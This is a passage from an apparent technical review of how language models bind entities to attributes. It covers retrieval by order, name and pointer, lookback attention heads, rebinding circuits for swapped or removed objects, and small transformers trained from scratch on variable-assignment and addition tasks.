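The full mixture averages 0.95. Exact order alone averages 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from treating all groups as equally likely. Removing the name has little effect when the answer comes first in its clause, and removing the pointer has little effect when the answer comes last, as the patching results suggest.

However, comparing 0.95 with 0.44 understates how much order matters. The version that scores 0.44 puts all the probability on one group, so it gets no credit when the model picks a neighboring group. When the probability is spread over the groups in a bell curve, order alone scores 0.69 to 0.84, and in Qwen2.5-7b it scores 0.77 to 0.87 on the two tasks the researchers fitted. Much of the older view's error is therefore that it treats order as more precise than it is.

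The 0.95 measures how closely the formula matches averages over many patches, not the share of answers it predicts correctly. The weights are fitted separately for each model, task and place of the answer. For 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers, few enough that its fit to thousands of distributions is meaningful. But these numbers don't explain why a model gives the name more weight in one place than in another.

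### Adding 10,000 tokens of filler

Lists of short clauses are unlike most real text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler between the groups, such as "this is a known fact" and "this logic is easy to follow". They tested Gemma-2-2b on the boxes task with up to 500 tokens of filler per group, or about 10,000 tokens in all.

The mixture stayed much the same until the text was about ten times longer. After that, the name lost influence, while order and the scattered answers around it gained a little. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable order information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but order was still fairly informative in the second half.

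The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents. This is plausible, since the model relies more on order as order becomes less precise. But the filler deliberately contained nothing the model needed to track. A real document would introduce other people and objects, which might interfere with retrieval by name and pointer as well.

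### How positional encoding changes the mix

All nine models in that study use rotary embeddings in every layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same patching method to 22 models, including nine "hybrids" whose positional encoding differs between layers. Command R7B and SmolLM3, for example, have no positional encoding in some layers, and Gemma 3 uses different rotation speeds in different layers. They tested each model on 29 combinations of task and question, with 1,000 pairs of texts per combination and 20 groups per text.

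The ratio of answers that followed order to answers that followed the name or the pointer ranged from 0.59 to 1.85 in the 13 models with rotary embeddings throughout, and from 0.28 to 0.53 in the hybrids. The two groups did not overlap overall, but they did on some individual tasks.

In fully rotary models, order accounted for more answers than either the name or the pointer did alone. Enouen and Galhotra's conclusion that these models rely primarily on order holds only in this sense, because the name and pointer together accounted for more answers than order did in nine of the 13 models. However, the ratio leaves out answers that fit none of the three predictions, which made up 6.5 to 43 percent of the total. If many of these are near misses by order, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results, the ratio understates the role of order.

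The 22 models also differ in training data, size and much else. For a controlled comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used three small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings, each with 665 million weights. The first has rotary embeddings and full attention in every layer. The second uses sliding-window attention in half of its layers, which lets a token attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. The third has the same windows, but its full-attention layers have no positional encoding. The table shows the models' results on the boxes task. The last column is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts an item's order index, where guessing would give 5 percent.

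| Model | By order | By name | By pointer | Other | Ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, full attention | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 24.1% | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| Rotary, with windows | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 31.9% | 0.40 | 91.6% |
| Rotary only in windowed layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 20.0% | 0.14 | 82.7% |

The windows alone did not reduce the use of order, but removing positional encoding from the full-attention layers cut the ratio by at least half and made the order index harder to decode. A probe for the object that each box contains was about 99 percent accurate in all three models, so the loss was specific to order. Further training on longer texts did not remove these differences.

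A likely explanation is that the layers with positional encoding can attend to only 128 tokens, while the layers that attend to the whole list have to determine the order without it. Enouen and Galhotra predict that a smaller window would strengthen the effect but haven't tested this.

They also argue that the shift has practical consequences. In one test, a long text contained four keys, each made of four words and paired with a number, and the model had to give the number for one key. When the keys had no words in common, the fully rotary model was right 97 percent of the time and the model with the least positional encoding 88 percent. When the keys shared two words, accuracy fell to 85 and 57 percent. But on two tests where the model had to return several numbers, the fully rotary model scored 35 percent on both, while the other model scored 81 and 86 percent.

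One would expect this if searching by name is good at finding relevant material but bad at telling similar names apart. However, the mix of mechanisms can't be the whole explanation, because the rotary model with windows also did worse than the fully rotary one on similar keys (75 percent with two shared words), even though it used order at least as much.

### Order and name inside one attention head

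*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents evidence that a single attention head can search both by order and by name. The study splits a head's comparison of query and key into parts.

The method is to find keys that match the query in one respect and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same. With $q$ for the query and $k^+$ and $k^-$ for the matching and non-matching keys, one computes

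$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\big]$$

Each term is a table of the average product of each number in the query with each number in the key. Subtraction cancels anything unrelated to the match. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference.

The texts listed nine objects in nine boxes. To isolate order, the researchers kept the queried object the same but shuffled the list, then compared the key at the box whose order index matched with the keys at the other boxes. To isolate the name, they made a copy of each text in which, for example, the jam in box Z became a pen. The order and the letter stayed the same, so only the name could make a difference.

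The researchers studied nine attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. The part that matched names usually had nine or ten dimensions, far more than the part that matched order. They then swapped one or both parts between the keys at the correct box and a wrong one. Swapping only the order part or only the name part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps of the same size had almost no effect. The results for Qwen3-4B were in the same direction.

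This also makes it possible to divide a head's attention score for each token into contributions,

$$\ell_i = \ell_i^{\text{order}} + \ell_i^{\text{name}} + \ell_i^{\text{rest}}$$

In one example, the name contributed more to the score than order did, though it also had more dimensions. Part of the score came from neither. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* did not look for a pointer, so some of the remainder could be reflexive retrieval. It is hard to say what else the remainder contains, because the method can find only what its users think to contrast.

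Another study, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), scored every head in a model on how far its attention depends on places or on items, using texts with 256 names and favourite colours. It reports that heads in early layers depend more on places and heads in late layers more on items. Some heads scored high on both, but that doesn't necessarily mean they combine two searches, since one of them spread its attention thinly over everything.

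### A description of behaviour or separate parts?

The formula only describes how the model responds when order, name and pointer conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the entire vector at the last token, so the patches don't show whether separate parts of the network handle each one. The "20 percent by order" figure comes from these conflicts and is not the share of ordinary questions that a model answers by order. When the researchers made order agree with the name or the pointer, the model consistently gave the answer on which the two agreed.

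Experiments that blocked attention between particular tokens provide better evidence for separate routes. When the answer came first in its clause, blocking the queried word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and to the token after that mention reduced accuracy to 6 percent. The effect was strongest in layers 8 to 12, where the model should pick up the pointer. When the answer came later in the clause, accuracy was still 90 percent after the queried word was blocked from attending to any of the listed items in any layer.

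Retrieving the answer by pointer takes an extra lookup that retrieving it by name doesn't, since the name is already in the question. Accuracy is high without that lookup, which suggests that the model can answer most such questions by name alone, unless the order index reaches the last token by some other path.

Order also works when it is the only signal available. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in signals whose name or pointer matched nothing in the original text, the model used order, with the usual scatter. Zhou similarly replaced the last token's vector in four-fact texts with one from a text about other people and foods. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the fact at the same place in its own list 81 percent of the time, Gemma-3-4B 72 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 51 percent. The order signal therefore carries over between texts, but these figures don't measure how much it matters when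 a name or pointer could also find the answer.

For some questions, order alone accurately describes the mechanism. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, gave Gemma-2-2B texts with ten groups and patched between pairs of texts in both directions. The order index correctly predicted both answers for only 24 percent of pairs. They then searched for a large set of texts in which almost every pair passed this test. Most of the questions in that set were about the first three groups or the last one. When they selected new texts by these positions alone, order predicted 90 percent of answers.

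A classifier that selected texts by features of the model's activations reached 98 percent. Unless the classifier simply picked fewer and easier texts, something besides position in the list affects whether the model follows order. Li and colleagues did not identify this factor, and the mixture formula has no term for it.

The formula also omits interactions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, because it only adds the three terms. When the name indicated a group near the one indicated by order, the name's effect grew and order's effect shrank. When the name and the pointer indicated nearby groups, the pointer suppressed the name's effect. Since the formula still fits so well, these interactions are probably small on average, but they would be hard to explain if the three searches ran independently.

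The three mechanisms may also explain less of how other kinds of network retrieve answers. Enouen and Galhotra tried the method on RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, which replace many of their attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. Nearly half of these models' answers matched none of the three predictions. Those answers could be near misses by order, or the result of a kind of retrieval that nobody has described yet.

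## The attention heads that fetch the answer, and what happens when a binding changes

The last token can find "Thailand" only if the vector at "Thailand" contains something that matches what the last token holds, whether that is an order index, a name or a pointer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention could do this matching. While processing the text, the model stores an address at "Thailand", next to the content it may use later, called the payload. When the question comes, the model forms a pointer, and an attention head compares it with the stored addresses and copies the payload from the token that matches.

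The head computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, then scores each key by its scaled dot product with the query. Suppose the key is (2, 0) at "France" and (0, 2) at "Thailand", and a question about Bob produces the query (0, 2). If we omit the division by $\sqrt{d}$, "France" scores 0 and "Thailand" scores 4, so the head puts 98 percent of its weight on "Thailand".

The pointer and the address match because the model copies both from the same source, such as the order index at "Bob". One copy goes to "Thailand" as the model processes the text. The other goes to the "Bob" in the question and from there to the last token. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. An induction head, by contrast, passes information only to the next token, not to the word's later occurrence.

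### Lookbacks in stories about belief

The evidence comes from short stories in which two people may not know what the other has done. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to give one person's belief about one container. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the right answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown". For Carla and the cup, Llama-3-70B-Instruct seems to reach "coffee" in four steps:

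1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" encode their order indices, "second person" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains copies of both indices, which form its address. The payload is another index, "second drink".
3. The names in the question pass the same two indices to the last token by layer 34. There they act as pointers, match the address at "coffee", and bring back "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
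4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, it leads attention to "coffee" again, this time to fetch the word. This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by patching one layer at a time in 80 pairs of stories. For the answer lookback, the other story mentioned Carla and her cup first and had her fill it with tea. Patching in the last token's vector from that story after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contains the word. Patching it between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is not the right answer to either question. A pointer to the first drink explains this, since the first drink is tea in the other story and beer in the original, and it is hard to think of another explanation that predicts "beer".

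To find the address, they used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vector at each drink with the vector at the same drink in the reversed story, which changed the indices but not the word. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when they replaced the vectors in layers 33 to 38.

Changing the indices at the people and containers required an extra step. The model copies both the pointer and the address from these tokens, so if both change together, they still match and the answer stays the same. The researchers therefore kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, and the answers switched in layers 20 to 34. Similarly, in Feng and Steinhardt's test, swapping the labels on one side reversed the answer, and swapping them on both sides restored it.

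A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which should change Bob's answer about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching that sentence from a story where Bob can see Carla changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were patched together, as expected if the sentence holds an address, the question holds a pointer, and both have to come from the same story. The payload is less clear. The researchers suggest it is the order index of the person being watched, but two characters are too few to settle it.

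Two characters are also too few to show whether order is enough. Each is at one end of the list, where retrieval by order works best, so the model might rely more on names in a longer story.

### Earlier searches for the heads

These patches show where and when the model holds each index, but not which attention heads move it. Two earlier studies had looked for those heads. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-13B values for x and y and asked it for, say, their sum. They wanted to find the components that copy the value of x to the last token.

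The model has 1,640 attention heads and MLPs, far too many to try every combination. Davies and colleagues instead gave each component an adjustable weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and replaced its output with

$$w\,v + (1-w)\,v'$$

where $v$ is its output on the original expression and $v'$ its output on an altered one. They trained the weights to produce a specified effect while patching few components, then rounded each weight to 0 or 1.

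They specified that the answer should change to match when the altered expression gives x a new value. When the expression only replaces addition with subtraction, the answer should stay the same, because a component that copies x doesn't use the operation. The table shows how often the first digit of the answer was as intended.

| Components patched | New value of x: answer changes | New operation: answer stays |
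|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% |
| Ten, trained for the first effect only | 93% | 11% |
| Ten, trained for both effects | 84% | 82% |

Training for the first effect alone selected ten MLPs, most of them late in the model, which probably write the finished result. Training for both selected nine attention heads, all in layers 11 to 19, and one MLP. These ten components also worked for multiplication (84 and 91 percent), which was not in the training examples. So the model seems to use the same components to fetch the value for different operations, before it does the calculation. Ten was roughly the smallest number of components that scored well, so others may take part too.

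Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a longer route in Llama-7B. Their texts put one object in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ended with "Box F contains the". They used path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another, and worked backwards from the answer. In the order in which the model uses them, the groups of heads do the following:

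1. At the first "F", heads collect information from that clause.
2. At the "F" in the question, heads pick up the object's position from the first "F".
3. At the last token, heads copy this position from the "F" in the question.
4. Other heads at the last token use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it.

The researchers pruned 18 attention heads that contributed little, which left 72 in the circuit. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and left the MLPs in place. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B.

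| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 1 percent. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit's 72 heads alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had strengthened the old circuit rather than replacing it. Fine-tuning had also added heads to the circuit. When the researchers searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72 and did the same jobs.

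Copying the output of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to that model's level. But these heads come last, so their output also reflects any improvement in earlier heads. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped, which suggests that fine-tuning improved more than the final step.

### Why updating is harder than recall

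In all of these texts, an attribute stays with its entity once the text has mentioned it. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a task in which this can change. The text describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, then lists up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, take one out, or move one between boxes. The model has to list what a given box contains at the end.

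Suppose Box 0 holds an apple and Box 1 a peach. The text continues, "Put the watch into Box 1. Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1." Box 1 now holds three objects, and the model has to collect them from three clauses. It also has to ignore the clause that put the apple in Box 0, which is no longer true. It can't correct the vector at the first "apple", because that token came before the move. The model therefore has to write the new state at a later token or work it out when asked what a box holds.

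Tests can easily miss this difficulty. Kim and Schuster reanalysed a 2021 study by Belinda Li and others, in which a probe read the contents of beakers from a model's activations with about 75 percent accuracy. In 87.6 percent of the cases, the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty. The probe was right in 3.1 percent of the remaining cases.

On the boxes task, Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline of guessing among the objects mentioned with the box. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. Unlike the other models, it had been trained on a lot of computer code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) examined the effect of code training using the same task and open models.

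Small models can update bindings, though. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories in which people carry objects from place to place. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the right and wrong locations. By this measure, a Pythia model with 410 million weights matched the 48 people they tested, who chose the right location 79 percent of the time. Two models with about 70 billion weights were nearly perfect. But they tested where an object ended up, which depends only on its last move, whereas the contents of a box can depend on every operation in the text.

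### Does the model update while it reads?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether CodeLlama-13B keeps a running picture of all seven boxes, as a reader might. They trained one set of probes on the last token's vector to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether it was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30 percent of the time (chance is about 12 percent), and the second was right nearly 90 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent).

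This leaves open whether the model keeps the contents of each box at some other token. But Tang and colleagues couldn't decode the updated contents from the operation sentences either. If the model applied the operations one by one after reading the question, the box's earlier contents should appear in earlier layers, but they didn't. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant clauses in parallel at the end.

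Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by patching. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the next sentence swaps the items in R and S. If the model updated everything at that sentence, it would give the sock the label of Box R. Their alternative is that the objects keep their original labels, 0, 1 and 2, and the model changes the label it searches for:

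$$\rho(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 1 \\ k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To answer a question about Box R, the model would start from label 0, change it to 1, and retrieve the sock from its original place in the text.

The patching results favour this account. Information about the object went straight from the first "sock" to the last token, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. Patching the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about the box in question. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. So the model stores something about the swap at the swap sentence but does most of the rebinding when it answers.

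### The rebinding circuit

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads, borrowing their scheme of groups from the circuit in Llama-7B. They describe five groups:

- Binding anchors write which box is which at the boxes' first mention.
- Swap position transmitters carry this information along the swap sentence.
- Position updaters direct attention to the box whose original contents the model now needs.
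- Dereferencers, at the end of the question, read the resulting label.
- Answer retrievers use that label to attend to the object and raise its score.

In Gemma-9B, no binding anchor survived pruning, perhaps because the vectors at the boxes already contain what these heads would add. The table shows how often each full model and its circuit alone preferred the correct object out of the three.

| Model | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
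|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 100% | 89% | 34% | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-12B | 100% | 91% | 38% | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3B | 71% | 71% | 34% | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-8B | 99% | 84% | 38% | 40 of 1,024 |

These figures overstate how complete the circuit is. In Gemma-9B, the correct object's average lead over the others fell from 8.87 to 2.76 when only the circuit was active.

The evidence is strongest for the dereferencers. In one test, the researchers copied only these heads' attention weights from a text that listed Box S before Box R, which put the answer in a different place. In Gemma-9B, this raised the score of the rabbit, the object at that place in the original text, by 6.79. In a control where the other text had new objects in the same arrangement, the new object's score rose by only 0.26. So these heads determine which position the model attends to and do not themselves carry the object.

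If these heads find the answer by comparing labels, changing the label in either the query or the keys should redirect their attention, and changing both should restore the match. Oh and Demberg estimated the difference between two labels by averaging over 100 texts, as Feng and Steinhardt had done, but they measured it within the queries and keys of these heads. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the new label and attention to the old one. A value of 2.66 means this ratio grew about 14-fold.

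| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma-9B behaves as the pointer and address account predicts. In the Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention, but changing the query did almost nothing, so the two changes did not cancel out when made together. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma compares labels in queries and keys, whereas Llama carries the label mainly in the keys.

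A key can attract attention only if a query matches it, though, so the Llama heads' queries must contain something that matches the keys. The researchers allow that these queries may encode the label in a way that an average difference misses. The evidence for a contrast between the two families also comes mostly from Gemma-9B. In Gemma-12B, all the effects were small. The researchers describe changing the query as the strongest intervention in that model, but changing the keys at the objects moved attention more (0.87).

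In all four models, changing the keys at the boxes alone left the answer almost unchanged, even where it moved a lot of attention. Changing the keys at the objects had a larger effect, which makes sense if the model takes its answer from the object's token.

### Removing an object

A swap replaces one label with another, but a removal leaves no object for a label to point to. Tang and colleagues found that models add and remove objects quite differently. CodeLlama-13B adds an object using a circuit much like the one for the initial description. The two circuits share few of the heads that bind an object to its box, but the heads in one circuit can largely replace those in the other, and both circuits send position information through the same subspace.

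To remove an object, the model marks the object's token in the "Remove" sentence, which lowers the object's rank among the possible answers. The mark depends little on which box the object was in. Erasing it at the object's token brought the object back into the answer, while erasing the corresponding signal at the box's number had no effect. The boxes task doesn't reveal this shortcut because each object exists only once, so an object removed from its box is no longer in any box.

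Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

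Erasing the mark at the single most effective layer corrected 59 to 74 percent of the errors in the first two situations. It corrected fewer in the third, where the model also has to keep track of which operation came last. The larger model made fewer mistakes throughout and almost none with the peach, so it must have some way to override the mark.

### Reread when needed, or kept in store?

If models work out changes only when asked, they may not keep a lasting record of bindings apart from the text itself. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) presents some evidence for this. Its texts give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting. In one experiment, the text gave two objects two colours each, then mentioned one of the objects again. The researchers trained probes to read the colours at that later mention.

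The object's own colours were only slightly easier to decode there than the other object's, by 0.07 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.09 in Pythia-2.8b on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues infer that the model rereads a binding from its source when needed rather than holding it in a persistent slot.

The effect is small and comes only from probes, which could have missed bindings stored in a form that is harder to detect. Still, Qwen chose the right colour for the right object and setting 85 percent of the time, so it had access to bindings that the probes could barely detect at the later mention. The vectors at the original tokens never change, so the information there is not lost. Rereading those tokens also fits the patching results, in which the model fetched the sock from its first mention even after the swap.

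### Looking at the right token is not enough

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested whether binding heads can be identified by what they attend to, using three models that use about a billion weights per token. Each text gave the cities where two people live, followed by a question about one of them. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that attended most selectively from the last token to the right city, and replaced each head's output with its average. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

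| Model | Normal accuracy | Selected heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37 | −6 | −8 |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −27 | −32 | +6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91% | −9 | −38 | about −6 |

In OLMoE, removing the selected heads had little more effect than removing random ones. In Pythia, removing the five selected heads improved accuracy. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of any text, and they attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one. Excluding such heads from the selection produced a set whose removal lowered Pythia's accuracy by 16 points, but the same filter discarded the useful heads in OLMo. In OLMo and OLMoE, accuracy depended more on heads that attend to the previous token, which a search for heads that attend to the answer would miss.

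This objection doesn't affect the ten components in LLaMA-13B, since Davies and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer. It doesn't affect the lookback experiments either, because they patched the vectors at tokens and selected no heads. In the Llama-7B circuit, Prakash and colleagues chose all the heads by path patching, but they could not establish what the group at the first "F" does and described its role from its attention pattern. Xu's objection applies to that description, but not to the group's place in the circuit. Oh and Demberg also selected heads by their effects, and tested the dereferencers' role directly. The objection applies more to the nine heads in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which were selected because they attended to the correct box. Swapping parts of their keys moved their attention, but this alone doesn't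 show that the answer depends on the heads.

Selecting heads by their effects does not make a circuit unique, either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted sequence-copying circuits from five sizes of Pythia, using words from four frequency bands. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections specific to one band worked nearly as well for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three bands recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. A list of 38 or 72 heads is therefore better evidence of how a model can fetch an answer than of exactly which heads it needs.

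## How small networks learn to bind during training

Researchers examined the circuits in Llama-7B and Gemma-9B only after training had finished, so those circuits don't show how a network learns to bind. To study the learning, researchers train small networks from scratch. They write the training data, so they know which pairs a network has seen and can keep some back for testing. When a network learns a shortcut, such as always naming the last attribute in the text, they can change the data so that the shortcut stops working. They can also save checkpoints (copies of the weights) throughout training and run the same experiment on each one.

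### Following a chain of assignments

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs such as this one:

```
m = 7
t = m
k = 4
r = k
s = k
p = r
#p:
```

The last line is a query for the value of p. Finding it takes three hops, from p to r, from r to k, and from k to 4. The other lines are distractors, with t leading to a different number and s branching off from the right chain. The real programs have 16 assignments, with letters as variables and single digits as values, and the answer is one to four hops away. The task therefore requires indirection, the most demanding criterion for variable binding.

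Models trained on simpler data had learned shortcuts, such as picking the number at the start of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made long chains more likely to grow, so that each program contained several, and included equal numbers of programs with one, two, three and four hops. They trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

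| Training steps | Accuracy | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | With a digit, but no method for choosing it |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly with the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | By following the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase works well because the first line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains tend to start near the top. In this phase, the model was right more than 90 percent of the time when the answer was on the first line and about 65 percent when it was on the second. Guessing among ten digits would be right 10 percent of the time. Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases.

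To see how the finished model follows a chain, the researchers ran each program alongside a copy with a different number at the start of the chain, such as "k = 9". They patched the residual stream from the copy into the original, one token and one layer at a time. If the answer changes to 9, the number has reached that token. In the example, the number would start at "4", move to "k" in "r = k", then to "r" in "p = r", then to "p" in the query, and then to the colon, where the model answers. The first move happens in layers 6 and 7, and the second in layers 7 and 8. One attention head in layer 8 contributes to both the second and third moves, which suggests that the model stores the number in a similar form at each token.

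The heads also need a way to find the right line. Wu and colleagues examined the residual stream at the right-hand side of each assignment and found 10 directions that encode the number and 26 that encode the variable on the left. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the variable directions did so 87 percent of the time. The vector at "4" therefore contains both "k", which the heads use to find the line, and "4", the value they retrieve.

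The model doesn't seem to keep a table of all the variables. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered the values of at most 31 percent of the assigned variables. Similarly, probes of CodeLlama-13B did not recover the contents of every box.

This account is incomplete for long chains. In four-hop programs, patching could not trace the number past the second token in the chain, although the model nearly always answered correctly. The model was also accurate on programs with up to 13 hops, as long as the answer was not near the top. A 12-layer model that starts in layer 6 and moves the number one hop per layer could not follow 13 hops. The model may shorten the chain first, for example by copying "k" to the "r" in "p = r", and patches that change only the number would miss this. Alternatively, these programs may be easier than they look, because 13 hops leave only three lines for distractors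 if the programs also have 16 assignments.

### Does the shortcut disappear?

This model kept one of its shortcuts after finding a general method, although people often describe sudden learning as a network discarding them. In layer 1, the trained model still copied the number on the first line straight to the colon. When that number was the right answer, patching the colon's vector at the output of layer 1 changed the model's answer more than 80 percent of the time. When the answer was elsewhere, later layers overrode the shortcut.

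The shortcut makes the model worse on programs of unfamiliar length. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The general method should have handled those programs too. This problem did not show up on programs of the usual length, where accuracy was 99.9 percent.

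Wu and colleagues conclude that the model builds on its early shortcuts rather than replacing them. That is true of the shortcut for the first line, but the one for the second line mattered only early in training. "Builds on" may also be too strong, because the patching shows that the shortcut and the general method work side by side, not that one uses the other.

To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another model without 10 percent of the possible variable-number pairs. It learned just as well and handled the missing pairs. So the model can bind pairs it did not see in training, but it had seen every variable with other numbers.

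### Why binding comes late

In these runs, accuracy stays flat for thousands of steps and then climbs steeply. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, explain such delays by the way attention learns. Training adjusts the attention score $s$ of the right token in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = A\,(g - \bar{g})$$

where $L$ is the model's error and $A$ is the attention weight that the right token already has. The term $g$ is the effect on the error of giving this token more weight, and $\bar{g}$ is the average effect over all tokens, weighted by their attention. Suppose a frequent but useless token, such as an equals sign, has a score 5 points higher and dominates the attention. Then $A$ is about 0.007, and the right token's score hardly changes, however useful that token would be. As $A$ grows, the adjustments grow with it, so learning speeds up.

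Zhao and Du tested the idea that frequent tokens delay binding, using a small transformer trained on artificial code. It learned faster when they blocked the training signal from symbols such as "=" and ";", and more slowly when they added noise to the signal from the variables. Removing frequent function words also sped up learning in a binding task in ordinary language. These results support the idea. In Wu and colleagues' model, though, the main competitor may have been the number on the first line rather than punctuation, and Zhao and Du did not test the programs Wu and colleagues used.

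### Looking up a number and adding it

Wu and colleagues' model only has to report a variable's value, but *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trains a model that must also use the value in a sum. In the input "c 5 f 17 + f 50 =", c is 5 and f is 17, and the model must compute f + 50. Addition is modulo 59, so the answer is 67 − 59 = 8. A sum can contain two numbers, two variables, or one of each. Random padding among the assignments keeps the model from relying on fixed positions.

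The model has two layers with one attention head each, and an MLP after the second. It is small enough for the researchers to work out the circuit from its weights:

1. In layer 1, the head copies each variable's name to the number after it, so the vector at "17" now contains "f". It also copies both terms of the sum, "f" and "50", to the "=".
2. In layer 2, the head compares the "f" at "=" with the names stored at the numbers and finds 17. It also attends to 50, and adds the value vectors of the two numbers together.
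3. The MLP turns this combined vector into the answer.

The circuit works like an induction head, except that the model first has to copy the name being looked up to the "=". The MLP receives nearly the same vector whether the sum is written as "f 50" or "17 50", so the model adds with the same mechanism in both cases. On its own, this part of the network gave the right answer for 99.94 percent of all pairs of numbers.

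Reusing the addition mechanism helps the model with sums it has never seen. Exoo and colleagues removed about 30 percent of the number pairs from the training data, whether they appeared directly or through variables, and kept certain variables out of one of the two places in the sum. The full model scored 99.4 percent on the missing pairs and 99.6 percent on variables in new places. But it needed enough variety in training. To generalise to all two-variable sums, for instance, it needed at least one such sum for every five without variables.

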